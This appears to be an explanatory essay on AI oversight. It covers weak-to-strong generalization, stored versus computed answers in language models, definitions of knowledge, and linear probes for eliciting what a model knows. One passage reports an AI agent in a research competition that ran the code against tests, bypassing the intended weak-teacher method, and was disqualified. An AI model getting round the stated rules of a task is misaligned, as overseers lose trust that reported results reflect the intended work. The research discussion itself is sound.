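# Stored knowledge and answers worked out on request in superhuman AI models

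## What is the difference between an answer a model holds and one it works out?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of its answers are more or less ready-made, because a fact in the training text left a trace in the model that a question can bring out. Other answers exist only because the model does further work after the question arrives. The distinction matters in AI safety because people want to supervise models that now outperform them at some tasks. An influential line of research, which began at OpenAI in 2023, rests on the hope that a strong model already holds the right answer, so that even a fallible supervisor only has to point to it. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on which kind of answer the supervisor wants.

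### How a language model produces an answer

A model's parameters are the numbers set by training, and a large model has billions of them. They stay the same from one question to the next and hold whatever the model has retained from its training text. A fact, such as a politician's birthplace, is usually spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes, so the parameters do not form a table of facts.

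Activations are the numbers a model computes from its parameters and the input it is processing, so a new question produces new activations.

A forward pass is one run of the input through the model's layers, which process it in sequence. Each layer transforms the activations from the layer before it, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, however hard the question is.

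A model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, so once it has written down a partial result, it can use that result in every later pass. The text a model writes for itself before it answers is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers do this training mostly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to a good outcome.

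A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true. The most common type, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. This involves very little calculation, so if the probe predicts the property accurately, the information was probably already in the activations.

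A stored answer is held in the model in a form that a direct question or a simple readout can bring out, while a computed answer exists only after further processing that follows the question. Every answer takes at least one forward pass, so both kinds involve some calculation, but the calculation only has to find a stored answer, whereas it has to produce a computed one that was nowhere in the model before. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it already knows or can already do, rather than teaching it something new.

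### Five questions

Five questions cover most of the range between the two:

1. In which town was a certain minor politician born?
2. Which politician was born in that town?
3. Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?
4. Is this 40-digit number composite, that is, divisible by some whole number other than 1 and itself?
5. Is this long new proof sound?

Suppose a politician sat for one term in a regional parliament, and a short encyclopedia article gives the birthplace. To answer where the politician was born, the model needs a trace of that article in its parameters, and the name in the question has to activate the trace and make the birthplace the most likely continuation. The model has no intermediate result to work out. If the trace is missing, thinking longer will not reliably produce the answer, because a birthplace cannot be deduced from other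 facts, and the surname and constituency allow a guess at best.

A model that can answer a question about a fact may fail when the question is reversed. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models that learn "A is B" from their training text fail to learn "B is A". In a standard test, which *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, the training sentences state that the invented Daphne Barrington directed the invented film "A Journey Through Time", always with her name first. Models trained on these sentences struggle when given the film and asked for the director. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that models have more trouble producing the answer to a reversed question than to a direct one, but do no worse on reversed questions when they only need to pick the answer from several options. So the models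 have stored the fact but have trouble recalling it, which is why Calderon and colleagues separate facts a model has encoded from facts it knows.

A chain of thought often supplies the path to an answer, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning helps even on simple factual questions with no logical steps. Stored and computed answers are therefore not cleanly separate, since a model may need to reason to recall a fact stored in its parameters.

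Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Training text surely contains both facts but may never have put them side by side. To name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, without writing out any steps, a model has to form the middle term, 86, in its lower layers and then use it in the remaining layers to look up the element. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in a small eight-layer model that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. They trained it on every fact separately and on joined questions built from only a subset of the facts. By the fifth layer the model had formed the middle term, and the layers above combined that term with the second half of the question. This worked when the second fact came from the subset used in joined questions. When the model had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy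 stayed near chance, even though it had learned both facts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the upper layers. On a plain factual question, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output, not to look anything up from a middle term. Extra training that made the upper layers start from a middle term substantially improved results on the failing cases.

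"Radon" is thus an answer the model computes from stored facts, and it can be present in the activations before the model has written a word. Large models can sometimes do this. Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of such questions correctly with no chain of thought, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. If a model is allowed to write "86" before answering, the question becomes two ordinary lookups.

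A model is much less likely to have memorized whether the 40-digit number is prime. There are 9 × 10^39 numbers of that length, and for almost all of them nobody has ever written down the answer. Some are easy to recognize as composite because the last digit is even or 5, or because the digits add up to a multiple of 3. For the rest, one classical method is to raise 2 to the power n − 1, where n is the number, and keep the remainder after division by n. If n is prime, the remainder must be 1, so any other remainder proves that n is composite. A remainder of 1 makes n very likely prime, and refinements of the test deal with the rare exceptions. For a 40-digit n, the calculation takes about 130 squarings, each applied to the previous result.

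The method is in every textbook on the subject, and a large model has certainly stored it, but the answer for this particular n doesn't exist until someone carries the method out. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough idea of how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes. A person with pencil and paper would need far longer than that to do 130 squarings of numbers this long.

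To judge the proof, a model must check that each step follows from what came before, while keeping track of definitions and cases over many pages. A gap in any step would change the verdict. Parts of this work draw on stored knowledge, such as the theorems the proof cites and the mistakes common in the area. A single pass might also produce something like a referee's first impression, which could be right more often than chance but would be based on how the proof looks.

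The last two questions also differ in how easily a supervisor can check the verdict. Anyone with a laptop can check the verdict on the number in a fraction of a second. To check the verdict on the proof, the supervisor has to follow the argument, unless the proof is in a formal language that a computer can check. A supervisor who can't follow the argument has to take the verdict on trust. A verdict that is more accurate than any its human checkers could reach unaided is a superhuman judgment.

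### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied by analogy how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. No broadly superhuman models existed yet, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

They began by fine-tuning the small model (continuing its training on one narrow task) with correct labels, and then had it label examples it had not seen. Those labels contained the small model's mistakes. Next they fine-tuned the large model, the strong student, on the flawed labels. Finally they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision; this is the strong ceiling. All three then took the same test, and one number summarises the result:

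performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A student would score 0 if it copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if all its labels had been correct.

In one of the smaller experiments, on recognising objects in photographs, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the pictures right. The student was built on DINO, a stronger vision model that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. The recovered gap is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 7.6 / 18.3, which is about 41.5%. A smaller DINO student reached only 60.7% on AlexNet's labels but recovered about 58% of its gap, because it reached only 63.7% on correct labels. The measure is relative to each student's own potential,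 so it can be high for a mediocre student.

The main experiments used models of the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, all yes-or-no questions about things like sentiment, common sense and ethics. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on these tasks when trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, recovery was roughly 10% and almost never passed 20%. This result is uncomfortable because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants. Adding a training term that let the student keep its own confident predictions when they disagreed with the labels raised recovery on the language tasks to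 nearly 80% when supervisor and student were furthest apart, but no method worked in every setting.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated the language experiments with openly available models. They found that strong models trained on weak labels recovered some of the performance gap on all 21 datasets that had one. Most of their attempts to improve on this basic method failed. They suggested that plain training on weak labels may bring out nearly everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks.

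### The premise

Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student model could outperform its teacher because a large model that has read an enormous amount of text should already represent the tasks that matter. The teacher would then only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows". For example, a model that can write complicated code should, intuitively, also know whether the code does what the user asked.

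Imperfect labels from a weaker supervisor can plausibly draw out answers that a large model already stores. If the model's activations already separate true statements from false ones, labels that are right 70% of the time are enough to indicate which of the many distinctions in the activations the supervisor means. The errors do little harm unless they form a pattern that the model can learn just as easily. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of such a pattern by adding the supervisor's opinion to the end of every question, which made it trivial to copy. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. They also found that, for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, and a linear probe on the unaltered activations achieved part of the gain from fine-tuning. These results suggest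 that the knowledge needed for those tasks was easy to elicit.

The argument is much weaker for computed answers. In the language experiments, the student gave its verdict through a small two-way output layer at the end of a single forward pass, without writing any reasoning. Suppose the same set-up were used to classify numbers like the 40-digit one as prime or composite, with labels that are mostly right. When the student has to answer, its activations very probably contain nothing that corresponds to the property, so training on the labels has nothing to select. The student can still learn shortcuts, such as looking at the last digit. It can also learn that only about one number in 92 is prime at this size, which makes "composite" right about 99% of the time on numbers picked at random.

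The strong ceiling would be limited in the same way, since correct labels give a single pass no more room to calculate than flawed ones do. The recovered gap could be close to 1 without the model ever using the ability it would have shown if allowed to write out the calculation. EleutherAI's remark about eliciting everything the model "knows" likewise applies only to what a student can deliver in a single pass.

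A defender of the premise could reasonably reply that the model also stores the method for testing a number, so the supervisor could elicit the method and let the model run it.

The reply does change what the labels have to do, though. They would have to reward a way of working, spread over a long text that the supervisor may be unable to follow, and a faulty way of working can still produce final answers that match the labels. The code example has a similar problem. If a model wrote a program after a long search, trying and discarding versions, its reasons for thinking the program is correct may lie in that search, and a single pass over the finished code might not contain them.

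Burns and colleagues saw part of the difficulty. Their students had probably seen many of the tasks in their training text, at least indirectly, and they warned that superhuman knowledge might be more latent (present in the model but not stated by default) and harder to elicit. The photograph experiment partly addressed this, since DINO had never seen a label. But a vision model recognises an object in one pass, and the student only had to read the result from DINO's activations. The experiment covers answers the model was never given, but not answers it has yet to work out.

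Later work has raised the scores a lot without settling this. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a near-lossless version of the method that learns when to trust the weak teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better training methods on a pair of small models. On judging chat replies, two of the researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days of work, and the agents recovered 0.97. When applied to other tasks with no changes except tuning, the agents' best method recovered 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

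Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they failed to elicit what the model could do. They had asked it to choose between two replies with a single token and had not tried letting it reason first.

The same project produced a small example of a worked-out answer. One agent had to predict whether pieces of code were correct, and it found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the result. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team disqualified the entry, which was fair because the aim was to learn from the weak teacher. Running the code was still the better way to find out whether it worked.

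## When does a model count as already knowing an answer?

A model doesn't necessarily know an answer just because it has information that determines the answer. A whole number has only one set of prime factors, so anyone who has the number has, in one sense, all the information about its factors, even if nobody can work them out. People who hope to supervise strong models with weak labels often say that the information is already in the model, but taken literally, that sets the bar for knowing too low.

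RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, the product of two secret primes, that the security company RSA published as a challenge. It was public for more than twenty years before anyone found the primes. Weis (2026) prints both in *RSA-896*, at 135 digits each, and dates their discovery, made with help from Anthropic's model Claude, to September 19, 2026. The search ran on idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Checking such a result takes a single division, as Hall explains for the smaller RSA-260 in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

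Having the information that determines an answer isn't enough to know it. Otherwise, anyone who copied out those 270 digits in 2010 would already have known the number's prime factors, and a language model that has stored the rules of chess would know the best move in every position, since the rules determine it.

### Logical omniscience

Most formal theories of knowledge assume that an agent who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Philosophers call such an agent logically omniscient, and no real agent comes close. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka named the problem of logical omniscience, which is to give a formal account of knowledge that allows people to learn something just by thinking.

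Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that must be true if the explicit ones are. Only implicit belief then has to include every logical consequence. This is an improvement, but it doesn't separate implicit beliefs that are easy to work out from those that are hard. The rules of arithmetic imply that 12 × 12 is 144, which takes a second to work out, and that both prime factors of RSA-896 end in 9, which took a great deal of computing.

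The philosopher Robert Audi made a distinction closer to the one between stored and computed answers. A dispositional belief is one a person already holds but isn't thinking about, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief if the matter comes up. Most people have never considered whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than a giraffe, but they would immediately agree that it is. Audi compared a dispositional belief to something in a computer's memory that is not on the screen, and a disposition to believe to something the computer would have to work out before displaying it.

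People can quickly give an answer they have never met before, though. In Aaronson's examples, most people have come across the fact that 91 is composite but may need a while to remember it, whereas anyone can see immediately that 83,190 is composite, even though hardly anyone has come across that fact.

To decide whether a person knows an answer, Aaronson looks at how fast they can produce it. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The first prime larger than that is also a specific number, and a program would eventually find it, but nobody would call it a known prime. Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no method for the second that is provably as fast.

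On this view, much of what we call knowledge is a method for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. This explains a puzzle Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't easily name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Confirming the product only requires a method for multiplication, and the one taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, whereas the fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

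Aaronson objects to this proposal too. Any single question belongs to many families. Whether 432,150 is composite is an instance of a problem people find hard (is this large number composite?) and of a trivial one (is this large number ending in 0 composite?), so a person knows the answer only after noticing the last digit. Complexity theory also describes how the work grows as questions get larger, which tells us little about questions of one fixed size. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10^60 steps, but that is a constant, so it formally counts as feasible. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the general problem.

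### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turns a related idea into a quantity that researchers can estimate from data. In its setup, someone predicts Y, with or without seeing X, using only predictors from a permitted set V. A predictor gives a probability to each possible value of Y, and its penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. The penalty is in bits, so a probability of 1 gives a penalty of zero, 1/2 gives one bit and 1/4 gives two.

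H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can achieve blind, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest they can achieve after seeing X. The usable information that X carries about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues require that predictors always be allowed to ignore X, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, which does not depend on how hard a prediction is to make.

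For the factoring example, let X be the product of two large random primes and let Y be the last digit of the smaller one. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the best prediction made without seeing X gives each digit a probability of 1/4, and H_V(Y) is 2 bits. Seeing the last digit of X doesn't improve the prediction. For example, RSA-896 ends in 1, as do 1 × 1, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 and 9 × 9, so its smaller prime could end in any of the four digits.

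The rest depends on V:

- If V contains every function, then one of them gives the correct digit for every X. H_V(Y|X) is 0, and the usable information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.
- If V contains only what one forward pass of a language model can compute, then as far as anyone knows no predictor in it does noticeably better than chance on primes this long. H_V(Y|X) stays at about 2, and the usable information is about 0.
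- If someone first runs a factoring program and shows the predictor the two primes, smaller one first, then even a very simple predictor can read off the digit. The usable information is 2 bits again.

These figures are averages over many numbers. A version for single questions compares the penalties with and without the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this version and notes that the score can be negative. Suppose the correct digit is 9, and a predictor gives it a probability of 1/4 without seeing the number but only 1/8 after a feature of RSA-896 misleads it. The score is then −1 bit, because seeing the number made the prediction worse.

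Running the factoring program did not change which digit was correct. The data processing inequality guarantees that no calculation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y. Usable information can increase because V is limited. A predictor that reads a program's output is equivalent to one larger function that runs the program on X and then makes the prediction. If V contains every function, it already contains this larger one, so running the program first gains nothing. If V is restricted, the larger function may lie outside it, and running the program first then allows a prediction that no predictor in V could make from X alone. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same Shannon information about any label as the plain text, though language-processing software can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message.

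A chain of thought can do the same job as the decryption program. Before a model has written anything, a simple readout may not reveal whether a 40-digit number is composite. After the model has carried out a test and written down the remainder, the same readout needs only the remainder.

The data processing inequality limits what reasoning can do. Everything a model writes without outside help comes from the question, the model's parameters, and randomness in choosing tokens. If neither the question nor the parameters hold any information about a politician's birthplace, reasoning can't supply it.

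The user of the definition chooses V, and a V that is too narrow or too broad gives a misleading result. If V is too narrow, the measure misses answers that are present but hard to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this point about highly nonlinear representations, which can have high total information but low usable information. A linear probe's failure to find an answer is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

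If V is too wide, the readout can solve the problem itself, and its success is then not evidence about the model. Aaronson discusses an argument that a waterfall can be said to play chess, because with a suitable code its final state stands for a good move. Using the waterfall would require a procedure that translates chess positions into states of water and back, and Aaronson argues that any such procedure would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. Similarly, a readout powerful enough to factor large numbers would find the primes of RSA-896 from the activations of any model that had just read the number, or from a photograph of its digits.

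H_V(Y|X) is also hard to estimate because it refers to the best predictor in V, which may not have been found yet. When a trained predictor fails, a better one in the same set might still succeed. The best known methods do improve. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit RSA keys in November 2026, though 2048-bit keys remain secure.

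### The extractor test

Cryptographers need to define what it means for a machine to know something because, for example, some log-in schemes have a user prove that she knows a secret without revealing it. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) builds on an earlier idea that a machine knows a secret if an efficient program, called the knowledge extractor, can output the secret by questioning the machine. The extractor can ask any question at any point in a conversation, but it can't look inside the machine.

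One of their examples uses two networks of points and lines, A and B, that are the same except for the labels on the points. The secret is the relabelling that turns one into the other. In each round the prover, who claims to know the secret, scrambles the labels of A to make a third network, H, and shows H to the verifier. The verifier picks A or B at random, and the prover has to show how that network matches H. A prover who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the two choices, so passes a round half the time. The extractor gets the prover's answers to both choices for the same H. Combining the match between A and H with the match between B and H gives the secret.

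The formal definition allows for provers who succeed only some of the time. If p is the probability that the prover convinces the verifier, and κ is the probability of success without the secret (here 1/2), then the extractor must produce the secret in an average number of steps no greater than

|x|^c / (p − κ)

where |x| is the length of the input and c is a constant. A prover who always succeeds has a margin of 0.5. One who succeeds 51% of the time has a margin of 0.01, so the extractor may take fifty times as long. The closer a prover comes to mere luck, the more work it may take to get the secret out.

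Suppose a model needs an hour of written search to find the two prime factors of a fairly long number. The extractor gives the model the number, waits, and copies out the factors. Bellare and Goldreich count each call to the machine as one step, however long the machine takes to reply, so this extractor counts as extremely efficient. By their definition, the model knew the factors before it began to search.

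Bellare and Goldreich deliberately defined knowledge in a way that treats a machine with a number's prime factors in memory the same way as a machine that factors the number from scratch. They strongly disagreed with earlier writers who had held that it makes no sense to talk about the knowledge of machines with unlimited computing power. Their definition suits a log-in scheme, which tests whether the other party can produce the secret. But a supervisor who hopes to pick out an answer with a probe needs to know whether the answer exists before the search begins.

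One remedy is to count the model's own calculation toward a limit on the extractor's computation. The model then doesn't know a number's factors if the limit is one forward pass, but does if the limit is an hour. Whether the model knows something therefore depends on the limit, much as usable information depends on V, the set of allowed predictors.

The budget doesn't solve a second difficulty, which is that some extracted answers are hard to check. The extractor can copy out a model's verdict on a long proof as easily as two primes, but the primes are easy to check and the verdict isn't.

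### Encoded and known

Both approaches take some care to apply to ordinary facts. The definitions that Calderon and colleagues propose are easier to use because they require only the model's answers, so they also work on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

The test starts with a fact from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question about the fact eight times, and a second model marks the answers. A question's grade is the share of its answers that are correct, leaving out any that are only partly right or impossible to judge.

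A fact counts as encoded if at least one prompt that resembles the training text gets a grade above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues use two such prompts. In one, the model has to continue the original passage from the point where the answer would appear. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence of the passage. They always switch off thinking for this test, because a model that reasons could deduce the fact or make an educated guess.

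A model knows a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on every question in a fixed set. Two of the four questions follow the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?), with two wordings for each direction. Suppose the model scores 8 out of 8 and 7 out of 8 on the direct questions, and 5 and 3 out of 8 on the reversed ones. If it can also complete the original passage, it has encoded the fact but doesn't know it, because its grade on the last question is only 0.375.

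These definitions depend on the words "at least one" and "every", so someone has to decide which questions are fair versions of the same fact. This brings back Stalnaker's puzzle. Most people can work out 43 × 37 but would struggle to name the factors of 1591, so whether they know that 43 × 37 = 1591 depends on whether the factoring question is a fair rewording. Calderon and colleagues count reversed questions as fair. This is reasonable for birthplaces and concerts, where the reversed question needs only another lookup, but it would be a poor standard for arithmetic.

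Calderon and colleagues also have a category, inference without encoding, for facts that a model doesn't encode but gets right once it is allowed to think. Of their categories, this is the closest to a computed answer. They consider it less reliable than recall and acknowledge that it may include encoded facts that their two prompts failed to bring out.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means to believe something. On one view, it means having a representation of it in the mind, ready for use in reasoning and action. On another, it means being disposed to behave as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the second view with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know next to nothing about what goes on in his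 head. Calderon and colleagues follow the second view and test models by their behavior, as we would have to test Rudolfo, while a researcher who fits a probe is looking for the representation.

### A graded scale

These definitions disagree about particular cases, but each of them is sensitive to how much help an answer needs before it comes out. This gives a scale, on which the five example questions take the following places:

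| Position | What brings the answer out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable now | A direct question or a simple readout | The minor politician's birthplace, if the article left a clear trace |
| Recallable in the right context | A passage like the original text, or a list of options | Which politician was born in that town |
| Computed within one pass | The model's own layers, with nothing written down | The element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death |
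| Computed through written reasoning | A chain of thought | Whether the 40-digit number is composite; whether the long proof is sound |
| Obtainable only with outside evidence | A document, an experiment or another person | The birthplace, if no training text mentioned it |

A question's place on the scale depends on the model. Some models need to write "86" before they can get to radon, so for them the Tesla question belongs one row further down. The place also depends on the details of the question. A single pass is enough for the 40-digit number if it ends in 5. The proof may need outside evidence if it relies on an unpublished result.

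An answer can also become readable while the model works. A model's verdict on a number may not be readable when the question arrives, but it is once the model has written it out. A probe fitted to the activations at the end of a chain of thought can therefore succeed where the same kind of probe, fitted when the question arrived, failed because the model had not yet worked out the answer.

RSA-896 doesn't fit neatly into any row. Its digits determine its factors, so finding them takes no outside evidence, but the calculation is far too long for a model to write out, and Weis needed graphics processors to run it. Whether this counts as the model's own reasoning depends on whether the programs it runs count as part of the model. Excluding them would be odd for an agent that routinely writes and runs code.

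### Degree or kind

There is a good case that the rows differ only in degree. Every answer takes some calculation, and the budget for it can grow a little at a time without crossing an obvious line. Recall and reasoning also overlap, since a model can recall some stored facts only after thinking. A model that names the right birthplace five times out of eight seems to be between knowing and not knowing.

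*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) discusses Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that anyone who defines belief by internal structure must say, even in cases between believing and not believing, that the person either has the belief or lacks it. The paper replies that accounts based on internal representations can handle in-between cases too. If that is right, finding out exactly how a model represents a person's birthplace might still not give a yes or no answer to whether the model knows it.

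On the other hand, some differences of degree are so large that calling them differences of degree is misleading. Aaronson compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. The gap between what one pass can do and the long chain of squarings that tests a 40-digit number is also very large. More layers or a better method would narrow it, so the border between the third and fourth rows will move as models improve. But for any given model, a single pass on such a number yields close to nothing, rather than a slightly less accurate answer.

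If the usable information about an answer is zero for every readout a supervisor can fit, no set of labels will help. The supervisor has to let the model work first, which changes the activations available to read. In that case, it makes sense to treat the line between stored and computed answers as a difference in kind rather than of degree, even if its position depends on the model and the readout.

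The last row differs in kind from the others, with no such qualification. A bigger budget or a better readout can turn a computed answer into one the supervisor can read, but neither can supply the politician's birthplace if the training text never recorded it, so somebody has to find the birth register.

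## What can a simple probe or a few labels read out?

If a model already holds an answer, a supervisor may need very little to get it out. The standard tool is a linear probe, which the supervisor fits on cases people can judge and then applies to cases they can't.

### How to fit a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. She collects statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Oslo is the capital of Spain" and labels each one 1 for true or 0 for false. She runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the last token. In a model of moderate size this gives a list of about 4,000 numbers per statement, h. The probe turns that list into a probability:

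p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. The rest of the formula converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible, without changing the model's own parameters.

The researcher then tests the probe on statements she didn't use to fit it, preferably about other countries. This test is necessary because a probe with 4,000 weights can match almost any labels on 1,000 statements, even labels assigned by coin toss.

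A cruder method helps explain why a few labels can be enough. She averages the activations of the true statements, subtracts the average for the false ones, and uses the result as the weights. A statement's activations also reflect its topic, length and grammar, but these vary in much the same way in both groups, so the subtraction mostly cancels them. The result is a direction in activation space, the 4,000-dimensional space in which each list h is a point. If the model represents truth consistently, this direction points from false statements toward true ones.

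An idealised case shows how many labels this takes. Let the two averages lie Δ = 4 units apart, and let the activations also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1, in each of k directions. With n labels, half of them true, the probe's expected accuracy on new statements is

Φ( (Δ/2) × Δ / √(Δ² + 4k/n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The perfect direction would give 97.7%. With k = 4,096, the probe gets about 72% from 100 labels, 92% from 1,000 and 97% from 10,000. If the random variation fills only 50 directions, 100 labels already give 97%. The number of labels therefore depends mostly on how many directions the probe has to search, and hardly at all on how difficult the statements are for people.

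If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the difference between the averages shrinks to 0.4 of its length but keeps its direction, so the researcher needs about six times as many labels to estimate that direction equally well. When Burns and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels for science questions, a probe trained on the model's activations became substantially more accurate than the labels it had learned from. When the labels instead came from a supervisor that used only some of the same activations, the probe could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor.

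### What a thousand labels can carry

A yes/no label carries at most one bit of information, so n labels carry at most n bits. Suppose a probe fitted on 1,000 labels gets 90% of a million hard yes/no questions right. If the answers have no pattern that the fitting procedure knew in advance, 90% accuracy requires at least 531,000 bits of information about the answers. The labels supplied at most 1,000, so the model must have supplied nearly all the rest. Without the model, 1,000 labels could raise average accuracy only from 50% to about 52%, even if someone chose them to encode the answers as efficiently as possible.

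This counting argument is the best general reason to think that weak supervision can bring out more than the supervisor put in, but it doesn't show that the model had stored the answers. A probe might need only 1,000 labelled sums to mark a million others as right or wrong. That wouldn't mean the model had memorised a million sums, because the model adds the numbers as it reads them. A short method can generate any number of answers, so the argument applies equally to a model that stores the answers and to one that works out each answer before the probe reads it.

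It also starts from a measured accuracy on the hard questions, which someone supervising superhuman judgments doesn't have. Labels on easy cases may select something that fails on the hard ones. Burns and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on the average puzzle, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

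### Making a concept salient

Burns and colleagues also tested linear probes on their strong models, using a subset of the language tasks. A probe trained on the final activations with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82%. So a weighted sum of the final activations did not capture everything the model could do. They then fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's flawed labels and trained a new probe on the changed activations, again with correct labels. This probe averaged 78%, which closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning.

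Burns and colleagues call a concept salient if the model represents it in a way that is easy to pick out, and they use the accuracy of a linear probe as one measure of salience. Training on the flawed labels made the correct answers more salient. Training without labels can also make a concept more salient. For example, a model trained to continue online reviews comes to represent very clearly whether a review is positive. They tried this on their hardest task, predicting which chat reply people prefer. When they first trained the student to continue the conversations, without telling it which reply had won, the share of the performance gap recovered rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

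The last step used correct labels, so the 78% does not show what a weak supervisor would get. The 72% may understate what the model represents, since the probe used only the final activations and other work has found the middle layers more reliable. The experiment also does not show where the extra six points come from. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the model may display an existing distinction more clearly, or it may calculate something new in its single pass.

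Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem about the first possibility. Each input represents a prompt and a reply, and is a list of d random numbers. The true reward is a sum of parts, one per task, and each part depends only on where the input lies along one hidden direction. The strong model's partial knowledge of each task is a subspace spanned by s basic directions, and the hidden direction is some unknown combination of them. The weak model is a small network that specialises in one task. The strong model draws inputs almost entirely from that task's subspace and adjusts its weights after the weak model scores each one.

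They show that about s^(3/2) weakly labelled examples bring a fixed share of the neurons for that task close to the hidden direction. The input size, d, affects this number only through logarithmic factors. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, this comes to 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Training the weak model takes about d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2) examples, where p measures how faintly the hidden direction shows up in the data. With the same d and s, and p = 4, that is about ten billion.

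As in the idealised calculation above, the saving comes from having fewer directions to search. But it requires the weak model's error to be no larger than about 1/√s, and the student can't align with the hidden direction more closely than that error allows. So the weak model in this theorem is narrow rather than badly mistaken. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks and a reward that is a polynomial in a single direction, which is unlike an answer that takes a long chain of dependent steps.

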